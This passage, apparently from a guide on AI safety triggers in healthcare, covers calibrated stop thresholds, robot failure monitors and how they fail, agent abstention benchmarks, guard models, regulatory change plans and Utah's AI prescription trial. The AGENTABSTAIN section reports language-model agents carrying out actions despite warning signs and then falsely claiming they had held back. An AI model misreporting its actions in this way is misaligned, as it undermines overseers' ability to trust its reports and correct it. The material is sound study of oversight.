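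Critics reply that a trigger protects nobody if people ignore it or switch it off. Korom and colleagues found immediately that AI Consult triggered too often, and they saw a risk that clinicians would begin to ignore its alerts. They also describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after a visit in the first month. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

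The critics are right when a cautious trigger set leads too many users to switch it off. If a cautious set catches 99% of hazards but a third of users switch it off, as happened with the 670G, it protects against 66% of hazards across all users. A more selective set that catches 90% and loses 5% of its users protects against about 86%. The cautious set is better, at 99% against 90%, if nobody can switch the system off and someone is always free to respond.

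Overcaution at launch is reasonable when the system handles few cases and its operator has assigned staff to answer every call. At a 5% false-stop rate, 100 harmless cases a week produce 5 needless calls, but 10,000 produce 500, so a team that starts cautiously has to reduce the rate before it expands. People who use a device alone at home may abandon it as early as the first week, so its designers should do more of the tuning in silent trials.

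The team should decide before launch how many false stops it will tolerate per shift or per week, then count how often people override or ignore a trigger. If that count rises, staff may have stopped paying attention to alarms, or they may be correctly rejecting bad ones. Someone has to review a sample of the ignored alarms to find out which, because reducing the number of alarms helps if staff are rejecting bad ones but could hide real hazards if they have stopped paying attention.

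## Can a system's own uncertainty serve as a trigger?

Someone has to think of a hazard before writing a trigger for it, and nobody had thought of the drip tube. An uncertainty trigger doesn't need a list of hazards, because it fires when the system's model has low confidence in its interpretation of the situation or its choice of next action, whatever the cause. One condition might therefore cover a trailing tube, an odd request and a corridor full of balloons. Like staff worry, it is a catch-all trigger, but it also works when no staff are present.

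The simplest trigger of this kind stops the system when the model's confidence falls below a fixed limit, such as 80%. But answers given with 80% confidence may be right 60% of the time, or 95%. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their raw scores are not a reliable sign of failure. A usable limit has to be set using cases where someone has checked the model's answers.

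### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for using a system's uncertainty as a trigger. Suppose a hospital accepts that its delivery robot may misunderstand 10% of spoken requests. For each request, a language model proposes several actions and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1.

1. Staff collect 99 requests and record the correct action for each. These are the calibration cases.
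2. Engineers give each case a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. A high score means that the model thought the correct action unlikely.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For each new request, the robot keeps every action that scores 0.75 or less, meaning that the model's confidence in it is at least 0.25.
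5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

A nurse hands over a box and says "put this in the fridge". The model gives 0.56 to the medicine fridge, 0.38 to the staff kitchen fridge and 0.06 to everything else. Two actions remain, so the robot asks which fridge she means. If she had said "the medicine fridge" and the model had given that action 0.93, the robot would have gone straight there.

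The 90th score is the right cutoff because, if the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and the correct action is then among those the robot keeps. With N calibration cases and an error rate ε, the cutoff is the score at place (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but with a poor model the robot keeps more actions and asks more often.

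### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If the robot asks for help, a person chooses from the remaining options or halts the task.

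In one test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen received ambiguous or potentially unsafe instructions, such as "put the bowl in the microwave" when one of two bowls was metal. The researchers set a target of 85% correct plans. They compared KnowNo with a rule that adds up uncalibrated confidences, having tuned that rule to the same success rate in simulation.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
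|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Uncalibrated rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target, but the robot asked for help in two-thirds of the tasks. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work might need fewer questions. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at multiple-choice questions, the plans still met the target but the help rate rose to 86%. The calibration keeps errors at the chosen rate, so a weaker model asks people for help more often.

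The gap between 87% and 76% has a different cause. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and a robot can choose the right bowl and then drop it. The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene is right and that the human helper always answers correctly.

Ten independent steps that are each 90% reliable all succeed only 35% of the time, so for long tasks Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. In a test in which a robot arm sorted toy food, the plan was right in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%. The robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

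Later work has tried to reduce requests for help. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with a measure of whether an action is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer actions remain after calibration, and reports substantially fewer requests. *CommCP* (2026) uses conformal prediction in the communication between cooperating agents. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes the approach as most useful where nothing can verify an action in advance. For example, a robot has no sensor that can detect which bowl the user had in mind.

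### What the guarantee means

The 90% is an average over cases like the calibration cases. Suppose the delivery robot receives nine in ten of its requests by day and the rest at night, when staff speak quietly and use more abbreviations. The correct action could be in the set for 94% of day requests and only 54% of night requests, and the average would still be 90% (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%). The 90% is therefore not guaranteed for any particular patient, room or shift. The hospital could calibrate separately for nights, but it would need enough night requests.

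The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so any one sample can give a threshold that does worse. With 99 cases, about one sample in twenty would give a threshold that works less than roughly 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter setting, which gave them 99% confidence that their threshold would meet the target. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

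The guarantee fails when conditions change. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the new requests do not come from the same source as the old ones, so the argument about ranks does not apply. The robot may make many more mistakes without asking more often, because its threshold still reflects the adult wards.

### Moving the threshold after errors

Adaptive versions of the method adjust the threshold during use. In a well-known one, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the working error rate α changes after every case:

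new α = α + γ(target − e).

Here e is 1 if the correct action was missing from the set and 0 if it was there, and γ controls the size of the step. A lower α makes the robot keep more actions and ask more often. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each error lowers α by 0.9 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.1. These changes balance at one error for every nine successes, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% even if conditions change, though this can take a long time. If α starts at 10%, the proven bound allows the average error rate to be about 9 points off target after 1,000 cases and about 1 point off after 10,000.

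The method also requires feedback after every case on whether the correct action was in the set. A nurse's answer provides this when the robot asks for help, but when it acts alone, a mistake is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. If the software counts every unreported mistake as a success, α rises and the robot asks less and less often. Feedback in medicine can also be slow, as in the AMIE study, where physicians judged the diagnoses from records eight weeks later. Because the threshold tightens only after errors, the method suits tasks where an error does little harm, such as delivering linen, better than tasks such as dosing insulin.

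### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether an input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of out-of-distribution input, which call for different responses. The system can sometimes clean up a noisy camera picture or replace it with one from a backup sensor. But a clearer picture won't help a network label a dog on the road if it has no category for dogs. A detector trained on people in summer clothes may miss someone in a winter coat.

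However, an input's unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. A delivery robot that has never encountered a Christmas tree could simply drive round it, but a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might stop the robot repeatedly in December. The same robot might misread a picture of a familiar corridor. A monitor could detect every unfamiliar picture and still miss most of the mistakes that matter, so Ferreira and colleagues want engineers to judge these monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch.

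### Failure detectors for robot policies

Many newer robots use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera pictures and an instruction directly into movements. One sign of uncertainty in such a model is the *entropy* of its possible actions, which measures how widely probability is spread across them. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. But entropy is also high when a robot could grasp a cup equally well from the left or the right, which is no reason to stop. Entropy can also be slow to compute. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which tested detectors on six real-world tasks, drew 32 samples for its entropy baseline and ran it on recordings because the baseline was too slow to keep up with the robot.

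*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a detector on the model's internal signals. The detector produces a failure score at each moment, and if the score passes a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that a fixed threshold works badly because these scores change during a task, so a single limit causes false alarms at some moments or misses at others. Both papers use conformal prediction to set the threshold, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calculates a separate one for each moment from successful runs. Calibrating on successful runs controls how often the detector interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many failures the detector misses.

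Detection times can be misleading. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines average detection time over only the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses most failures can still look fast. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares alarms with the moment the failure began, which is more informative, but even an early alarm is useless if nothing can be done by then.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether alarms came in time. They ran two robot models in simulation, saved the state at regular intervals, and restarted failed attempts from each saved point to see whether they could still succeed. For the model OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failures had a saved point from which continuing gave at least an even chance of success. A scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, let go if necessary and pulled back, raised that number to 33. The last such point typically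 came at step 64 of 220.

One of the tested monitors raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time. Its threshold was meant to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm, out of 220 steps | 133 | 129 |
| False alarms in successful attempts | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays | 1.01% | 0.45% |

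The detection rate was 88%, but the average alarm came about 70 steps after the typical last chance to recover. Every monitor in the study was late in more than half of the failures that the robot could have recovered from by carrying on. Alarms at random moments were also late in about 73% of recoverable failures for OpenVLA-OFT, because the last chance often comes early. The detection scores also made the monitors look better than they were, because every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly.

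The last row of the table uses the same reasoning as the cost rule for false stops. In the study's cost model, one reset equals ten typical successful attempts. Stopping a doomed attempt at its first step saves less than a quarter of a reset, whereas a false alarm wastes more than a whole one. Even a perfect detector could raise false alarms in only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts before the waste outweighed the savings. These numbers depend on failures being harmless, as they were in the simulation. For a robot holding a patient, a missed failure would do far more harm, so a higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable, though a late alarm would still not prevent a fall.

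The study also shows that a threshold can transfer badly to new tasks. A detector modelled on SAFE, with a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, had a rate of 26.5% on tasks held back from training. *SAFECAST* (2026) aims to make such detectors more reliable when conditions change. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, still counts intervention triggered by uncertainty among the field's immature areas.

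### Do language-model agents know when to stop?

An agent that books travel or edits records could in principle stop by itself whenever it lacks a good reason to continue. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on this with a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask about the other. The two tasks differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

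Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%), and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have done. They did best when a necessary tool was missing (67% of pairs) and worst when two sources contradicted each other (28%). They were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to report information.

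In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, a tool had already returned the information showing that the agent should stop, and the agent carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks they should have declined, agents did the wrong thing and then claimed to have held back, so an agent's own account can't serve as evidence that it stopped. General progress in models doesn't guarantee more restraint. Restraint improved across successive Claude and Gemini models, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

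A separate model can decide instead. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to review each action an agent proposes and choose whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They collected 9,203 labelled actions. Some came from real office and business software, including a health-records system, running on test data, and others from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

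The guard gives a probability to each choice. If "refuse" is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and lets the action through if q reaches a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, q is 0.625. With the main threshold of 0.68, the guard asks. With the threshold of 0.38 that worked best for a ticketing system, it executes. For a password store, the best threshold was 0.78.

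| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 72.7% |
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Correctly refused harmful actions | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples with the researchers' labels, while the other models had only a prompt. The researchers also used the test set to choose the 0.68 threshold, though a threshold chosen on separate data gave similar results. On an email service held back from training, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4%, and its rate of needless questions rose from 5.1% to 16.5%. It still beat Claude Opus 4.7 there, but by less than five points. The "best" thresholds minimise the sum of the two error rates, which treats a needless question as being as bad as an unauthorised action. A hospital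 would need to choose its own threshold based on how serious each error would be.

### Dividing the work

Some of what looks like uncertainty can be written down as explicit preconditions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose *informed abstention*, in which an agent pauses when a specific precondition is unmet, regardless of its confidence. If a required detail is missing, it asks for that detail. If it cannot confirm the current state of the system, it makes one limited check and hands over if that fails. If an action would create a commitment nobody has approved, it asks for approval. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" would have to ask which Sarah, how much and why, even if it had high confidence in all three answers. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such rules blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and left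 75–92% of authorised scenarios usable. Designers still have to write the preconditions for each tool, but this is easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

For the cases that remain, the response to uncertainty should depend on what is at stake. In the CURE-AI framework, Zikos and colleagues propose that a clinical system should defer to a person when

uncertainty × clinical risk > safety threshold.

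With a threshold of 1, an uncertainty of 0.2 would be acceptable for a decision with a risk of 2 but not for one with a risk of 10. The proposal also separates uncertainty that another test could reduce from natural variation between patients, for which the system should not order more tests. A hospital would also have to choose the scales for uncertainty and risk.

The formula also shows that an uncertainty trigger cannot catch errors made with high confidence. If a system is wrong but its uncertainty is only 0.01, the product is 0.1 even for a decision with a risk of 10, which is too low to trigger a call. The delivery robot that caught the drip tube had no basis for high uncertainty, because its sensors showed a clear path. Conformal prediction limits how often such errors occur on average, but it cannot identify them, and its limit holds only while conditions stay the same.

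Named hazards should therefore have written triggers that work regardless of the model's confidence, preferably using a separate sensor or record. Uncertainty triggers can catch some cases the list omits, especially ambiguous requests and unfamiliar scenes. Neither kind of trigger catches an error that is unlisted and made with confidence. A hospital can at least estimate how common these errors are by having staff check a random sample of the decisions the system made without asking. If they find no errors in 300 decisions, the rate is probably below 1%. The same checks would supply the feedback that an adaptive threshold needs.

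## How can triggers be relaxed without losing safety?

After months with many needless calls and few misses, the people who work with a system will want to relax its triggers. They can move a threshold, remove a trigger, or widen the system's *scope*, meaning the tasks, cases and settings in which it may act without prior human approval. The table includes a second imaginary system, which answers patients' messages for a clinic and passes a message to a nurse when it is less than 95% confident.

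| Change | Delivery robot | Message system | Cases that need evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Stop at 0.8 m instead of 1.0 m | Pass on messages below 90% confidence instead of 95% | Those between the old threshold and the new one |
| Remove a trigger | Keep driving when one camera fails | Stop passing on every message about a new medicine | Those that only this trigger caught |
| Widen the scope | Work on the children's ward | Answer pregnant patients | All the new ones |

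Moving a threshold is the easiest change to study in advance. While the 95% limit is in force, a nurse handles every message between 90% and 95%, and the clinic can record what the system would have replied and whether the message needed a nurse. The system's record on messages above 95% is weaker evidence, because those messages were easier for the model.

Removing a trigger is harder to study because the harm that a working trigger prevents never appears in the records. Where it is ethical, a hospital can first switch the trigger off for randomly chosen cases and compare the results with those where it stays on.

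When the scope widens, there may be no relevant records. Records of trips on adult wards are poor evidence for children, who may run at the robot or climb on it, so a children's ward needs its own silent running and supervised use.

### Tightening automatically, loosening by approval

Eide and Holt's *ARC-2* proposes restricting a robot automatically when there is confirmed evidence of a problem, but giving it more freedom only after people have reviewed the evidence. The rule is asymmetric because a needless restriction is easier to reverse than an injury. Their earlier proposal, *ARC*, would suspend a robot's permission automatically after a minor injury or a near miss, and revoke it after any harm to a vulnerable person. A long period of good results would only make the robot eligible for a review.

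The review is necessary because better results can have several causes. The delivery robot may call for help less often because its software has improved, or because staff have stopped giving it difficult errands. Adaptive conformal thresholds loosen a little after each success, which breaks the asymmetric rule unless designers cap the loosening.

Automatic tightening has its own risks. A false alarm from the monitoring software could stop a robot at a dangerous moment, and an attacker could cause one on purpose. Restrictions can also accumulate. If the worst score ever recorded set a robot's limits permanently, sensor faults alone would eventually leave it with no permission to do anything. Eide and Holt therefore set out a way back for restricted robots:

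1. A person confirms every action with consequences before the robot carries it out.
2. The robot works under full supervision for a set period.
3. Auditors check the cause of the problem and the repair.
4. A robot whose permission was revoked also goes through certification again.

They add that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

### How many reviewed cases are enough?

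Suppose the clinic will lower its threshold to 90% only if it has 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the newly released messages would have needed a nurse. Here the miss rate is a share of all the messages released, not of the hazardous ones. By the 3/n bound, this takes about 600 independent cases without a miss (598 by the exact formula). To allow for one miss, the clinic needs enough cases that a system with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would have only a 5% chance of at most one miss:

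0.995ⁿ + n × 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 947.

| Misses allowed | Reviewed cases needed | Chance that a system with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 | 55% |
| 1 | About 950 | 76% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 87% |

As the last column shows, a system five times better than the limit would still fail the smallest test almost half the time, which is a reason to plan for more than 600 cases.

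All these cases must come from the band between 90% and 95%. If the clinic gets 2,000 messages a week and one in ten falls in the band, it can collect 600 in three weeks. But three weeks in June will include few patients with flu, so the clinic may want to spread the sample over a longer period.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every miss. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a clinician who barely edits a system's draft may have found it accurate or not read it carefully. If reviewers notice only 80% of misses, a true rate of 0.5% looks like 0.4%, and the clinic needs about 750 clean cases instead of 600. Reviewers are less likely to overlook errors if they judge each message before seeing the system's reply.

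### Why stopping at a good moment breaks the test

The clinic has to choose between the 600-case and 950-case tests before it starts. Suppose it aims for 600 clean cases, finds one miss, and carries on to 950. A system whose true miss rate is 0.5% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 8%. If the clinic extends the test twice more, to allow for two misses and then three, that probability reaches about 11%.

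Restarting the count after each miss is worse, because an unrepaired system can eventually pass by chance. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% will produce a run of 600 clean cases after an average of about 3,850 cases, which takes 19 weeks at 200 messages a week in the band. A new count is reasonable only if engineers have repaired the fault, because they are then testing a different system.

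A *sequential test* lets people check the results after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald published the best-known version in 1945. The clinic compares two possible miss rates, an unacceptable 0.5% and a good 0.1%, and keeps a running score that starts at 1.

- After each case without a miss, it multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004.
- After each miss, it multiplies the score by 0.001/0.005, or 0.2.
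- It approves the change if the score reaches 20.

The score measures how much better a rate of 0.1% fits the results than a rate of 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the score stays the same on average from one case to the next, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the clinic checks it. If the true rate is higher, the chance is lower.

The score reaches 20 after about 750 clean cases, and each miss adds about 400 more. That is about 150 more clean cases than the fixed test needs, but the clinic can stop at any time. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would need about 1,250 cases on average. The clinic still has to choose the two rates and the target score beforehand, because changing them after seeing the results would bring back the same problem.

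### Enlarging a safe set step by step

The message system's results are either right or wrong, but robots often provide a more informative measurement, such as how much space was left when the robot stopped. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses measurements like this to explore new settings gradually. The 2021 survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* calls it the first algorithm of its type and says it aims for no failures during the search.

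SafeOpt starts from settings that engineers already know are safe. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, then estimates the safety measurement at every setting, with a range that is narrow near tested settings and wide elsewhere. If l(x) is the bottom of the range at a permitted setting x, and h is the safety limit, a new setting x′ joins the permitted set when

l(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

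L is the most that the measurement can change per unit of change in the setting.

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers want to know how fast it can drive and still stop at least 0.30 m from a standing patient. It begins to stop 1.0 m away, and each extra 1 m/s of speed reduces its clearance by at most 1.2 m.

| Speed tested | Bottom of the range for clearance | Fastest speed now permitted |
|---|---|---|
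| 0.50 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.87 m/s |
| 0.87 m/s | 0.42 m | 0.97 m/s |
| 0.97 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.98 m/s |

In the first row, the robot has 0.45 m to spare, which allows another 0.45/1.2 ≈ 0.37 m/s. The steps get smaller as the robot approaches the limit. At each step, SafeOpt takes the permitted settings that might be the best or might enlarge the set, and tests the one with the widest range.

With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, provided that the starting settings are safe, L is not too small, and the statistical model suits both the way the measurement varies and the noise in it. Conditions must also stay the same, since smoother flooring would invalidate the earlier results. The algorithm can't reach a safe range of settings that lies beyond an unsafe one.

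Later versions relax some of these assumptions or extend the method:

- *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes the need to specify L. It tunes the controller of a small four-rotor drone and relies on the statistical model's own range to decide which settings are safe.
- *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once, for tuning robots.
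- *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) subtracts an extra allowance for how much conditions may have changed since the last measurement.

A robot that explores a building has to be able to get back. A corridor may be safe to enter but end in a ramp that the robot can't climb back up. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore adds a place to the safe set only if the robot can reach it safely and return from it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to robots whose movements don't always have the intended result. It keeps a set of places that are safe on a pessimistic estimate, and an optimistic set of places that might turn out to be safe.

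The method has been harder to apply to patients, because a bad setting can hurt someone and its effect may take days to appear. StageOpt, a successor that first enlarges the safe set and then searches it for the best setting, was tried in clinical experiments on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Stimulation can be adjusted within a session, whereas a drug that builds up over a week may do harm before the first useful measurement.

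### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the regulator approves specified future changes along with the original device. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve such plans. FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In an earlier edition, from December 2024, FDA recommended that a plan describe each change, the tests it must pass, and its benefits and risks.

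| Suitable for a plan | Usually needs a new submission |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model to improve its accuracy | A new intended use |
| Adding scanners or phones that meet a stated specification | A new type of camera that the plan does not mention |
| Improving performance for a subgroup of the original patients | Patients outside the original population |
| A lower false-alarm rate, within a stated limit on lost sensitivity | A claim to predict an emergency before it starts |

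The false-alarm entry comes from a hypothetical intensive-care monitor in the guidance. Its manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. Comparing with the original prevents small losses from accumulating over successive updates. Suppose the original monitor detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is one percentage point. Sensitivity would stay at about 94% or above, but if each version were compared only with the previous one, it could fall to 90% after five updates.

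The manufacturer must also follow the agreed tests. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The company would need a new submission even though the plan included the change.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, an authorised software device that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the developers also compared its performance in subgroups with the previous version's. This shows that a plan can work for retraining, but it is not an example of a regulator approving a looser trigger or a wider scope in advance.

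The International Medical Device Regulators Forum would also limit plans to a device's original purpose, in its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It wants manufacturers to assess changes both individually and together, and to be able to block any change that fails its tests. The document isn't binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device law would also introduce change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that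 such foresight is often impossible for innovative AI devices. A plan is therefore better suited to a threshold the manufacturer expects to adjust than to a new group of patients.

### Distance from a certified baseline

*ARC-2* applies a similar idea to robots while they are in use. Certification defines a baseline B, which is the range of behaviour and conditions that assessors tested. If S(t) is the robot's state at time t, its deviation is

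Δ(t) = the distance from S(t) to the nearest point of B.

Δ is zero inside the certified range and grows as the robot moves away from it. No instrument measures Δ directly, so Eide and Holt propose monitoring many indirect signs, such as software versions, task results and sensor logs. They sort the resulting triggers into four layers.

| Layer | Fires when | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | There is a collision or excessive force, or the robot suddenly leaves its operational design domain | Begin the stopping sequence at once |
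| Failure of one ability | The robot becomes much worse at, for example, noticing people | Narrow its scope and test it again |
| Spiral | Deviations are large, growing fast and linked across several subsystems | Narrow its scope and test it again, then suspend or revoke permission if the problem continues |
| Combined score | Smaller deviations add up | Monitor more closely or add human oversight |

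With separate layers, a serious fault gets a response even if it affects only one part of the robot. A robot that can no longer detect people, for example, needs an immediate response even if its wheels and battery are working.

The environment can also drift while the robot stays the same. Suppose a ward gradually takes in frailer patients. The robot drives as it did during certification, but assessors never tested it among people who fall so easily. Eide and Holt would recertify the robot or revise its operational design domain, without restricting it in the meantime. That is a weakness, because the robot would keep its full permission in untested conditions. A hospital could lower the robot's speed until the review is complete.

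*ARC-2* is a draft with no field data. Eide and Holt do not propose threshold values, and they invite hospitals and other operators to contribute measurements. *ARC* also limits where evidence counts. Permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, and experience in a hospital can't justify use in a private home. This is strict, but it prevents an operator from presenting years of work in easy settings as evidence about a harder one.

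### What happens when review ends

Once the clinic lowers its threshold to 90%, no nurse reads the messages in the band. If the system wrongly reassures a patient, the clinic finds out only if she complains or returns with a worse problem. Recorded misses may fall to zero because nobody is looking for them. The same problem arises wherever an operator reduces review in stages, as in Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals.

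The main remedy is to keep reviewing a random sample. If reviewers check a share s of cases and recognise every miss they see, the average number of misses up to and including the first one they find is

1/s.

With a 1% sample, about 100 misses will have occurred by the time the sample catches one, and with a 10% sample, about 10. These numbers are the same whether misses are common or rare, though rare ones take longer to accumulate. The clinic can therefore set the sampling rate by deciding how many misses it could accept before discovering a problem.

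The clinic can also concentrate its reviews where the evidence is newest. A 1% sample of all 2,000 weekly messages gives 20 reviews, but only about two fall in the newly released band. Using all 20 on the band would check 10% of its messages, though the clinic would need some further reviews elsewhere in case older parts of the system get worse. Even at 20 reviews a week, collecting 600 cases from the band takes 30 weeks, compared with three weeks when a nurse handled every message in it. Gathering the evidence is therefore much faster before the trigger is relaxed than afterwards.

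Random review often finds an error after the patient has acted on the reply, so Poursoltan and colleagues recommend measuring whether reviewers detect errors in time to correct them. Reviewers who find nothing for months may stop reading carefully. The clinic can mix in test messages with known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. A sample may also miss a very rare but fatal error, so a trigger for that hazard should stay in place even if it causes many false stops.

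Commercial pressure mostly pushes companies to loosen triggers. A needless call visibly takes up staff time, whereas a missed hazard may harm a patient without appearing in the company's accounts. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes an FDA official who said that some companies "go a little too big" with their change control plans and even try to modify a device's intended use.

The person who approves a looser trigger should therefore not be rewarded for approving it. Before the change takes effect, that person should also set the size of the continuing sample and the conditions for going back to the old trigger. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether they need criteria for returning a device to an earlier version. The 95% threshold could be restored automatically whenever reviewers find too many misses or don't finish the week's sample, so the clinic can't save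 money by dropping the reviews.

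## What has Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals shown?

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions for its residents, under a plan that reduces physicians' checks in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the country's first state-approved programme of its kind. Doctronic, the company that runs the system, also sells video visits with physicians. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend some rules so that companies can test products.

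### The interview and the triggers

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. A renewal has four steps.

1. The patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
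2. The software matches the name and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records.
3. The AI interviews the patient. It covers the drug and dose, the reason for taking it, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness, laboratory tests and current symptoms.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

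The agreement gives several conditions for stopping.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Surescripts shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose | A physician licensed in Utah takes over |
| The case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing complications | A physician decides |
| The patient asks for a human | A physician reviews the request |
| The pharmacist is concerned about a renewal | The pharmacist passes it to a Doctronic physician |
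| The software cannot verify the patient or read the label | It declines and gives an email address for technical support |

The pharmacist's power to escalate is a catch-all trigger, and it stays in place when physicians check fewer renewals. Doctronic has to mark each AI renewal so the pharmacist knows which ones to look at closely. In the last row, the patient is sent to technical support instead of a clinician, which is a poor response if the label is smudged and the patient has two tablets left.

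"Too complex" means above "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not give the thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether they are complete. The state was more specific in a similar trial with another company, Legion. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system must hand over if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy. Doctronic's agreement does not mention suicidality, mania or pregnancy, though it allows renewals of several antidepressants. Doctronic's system may still check for them.

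### The permitted drugs

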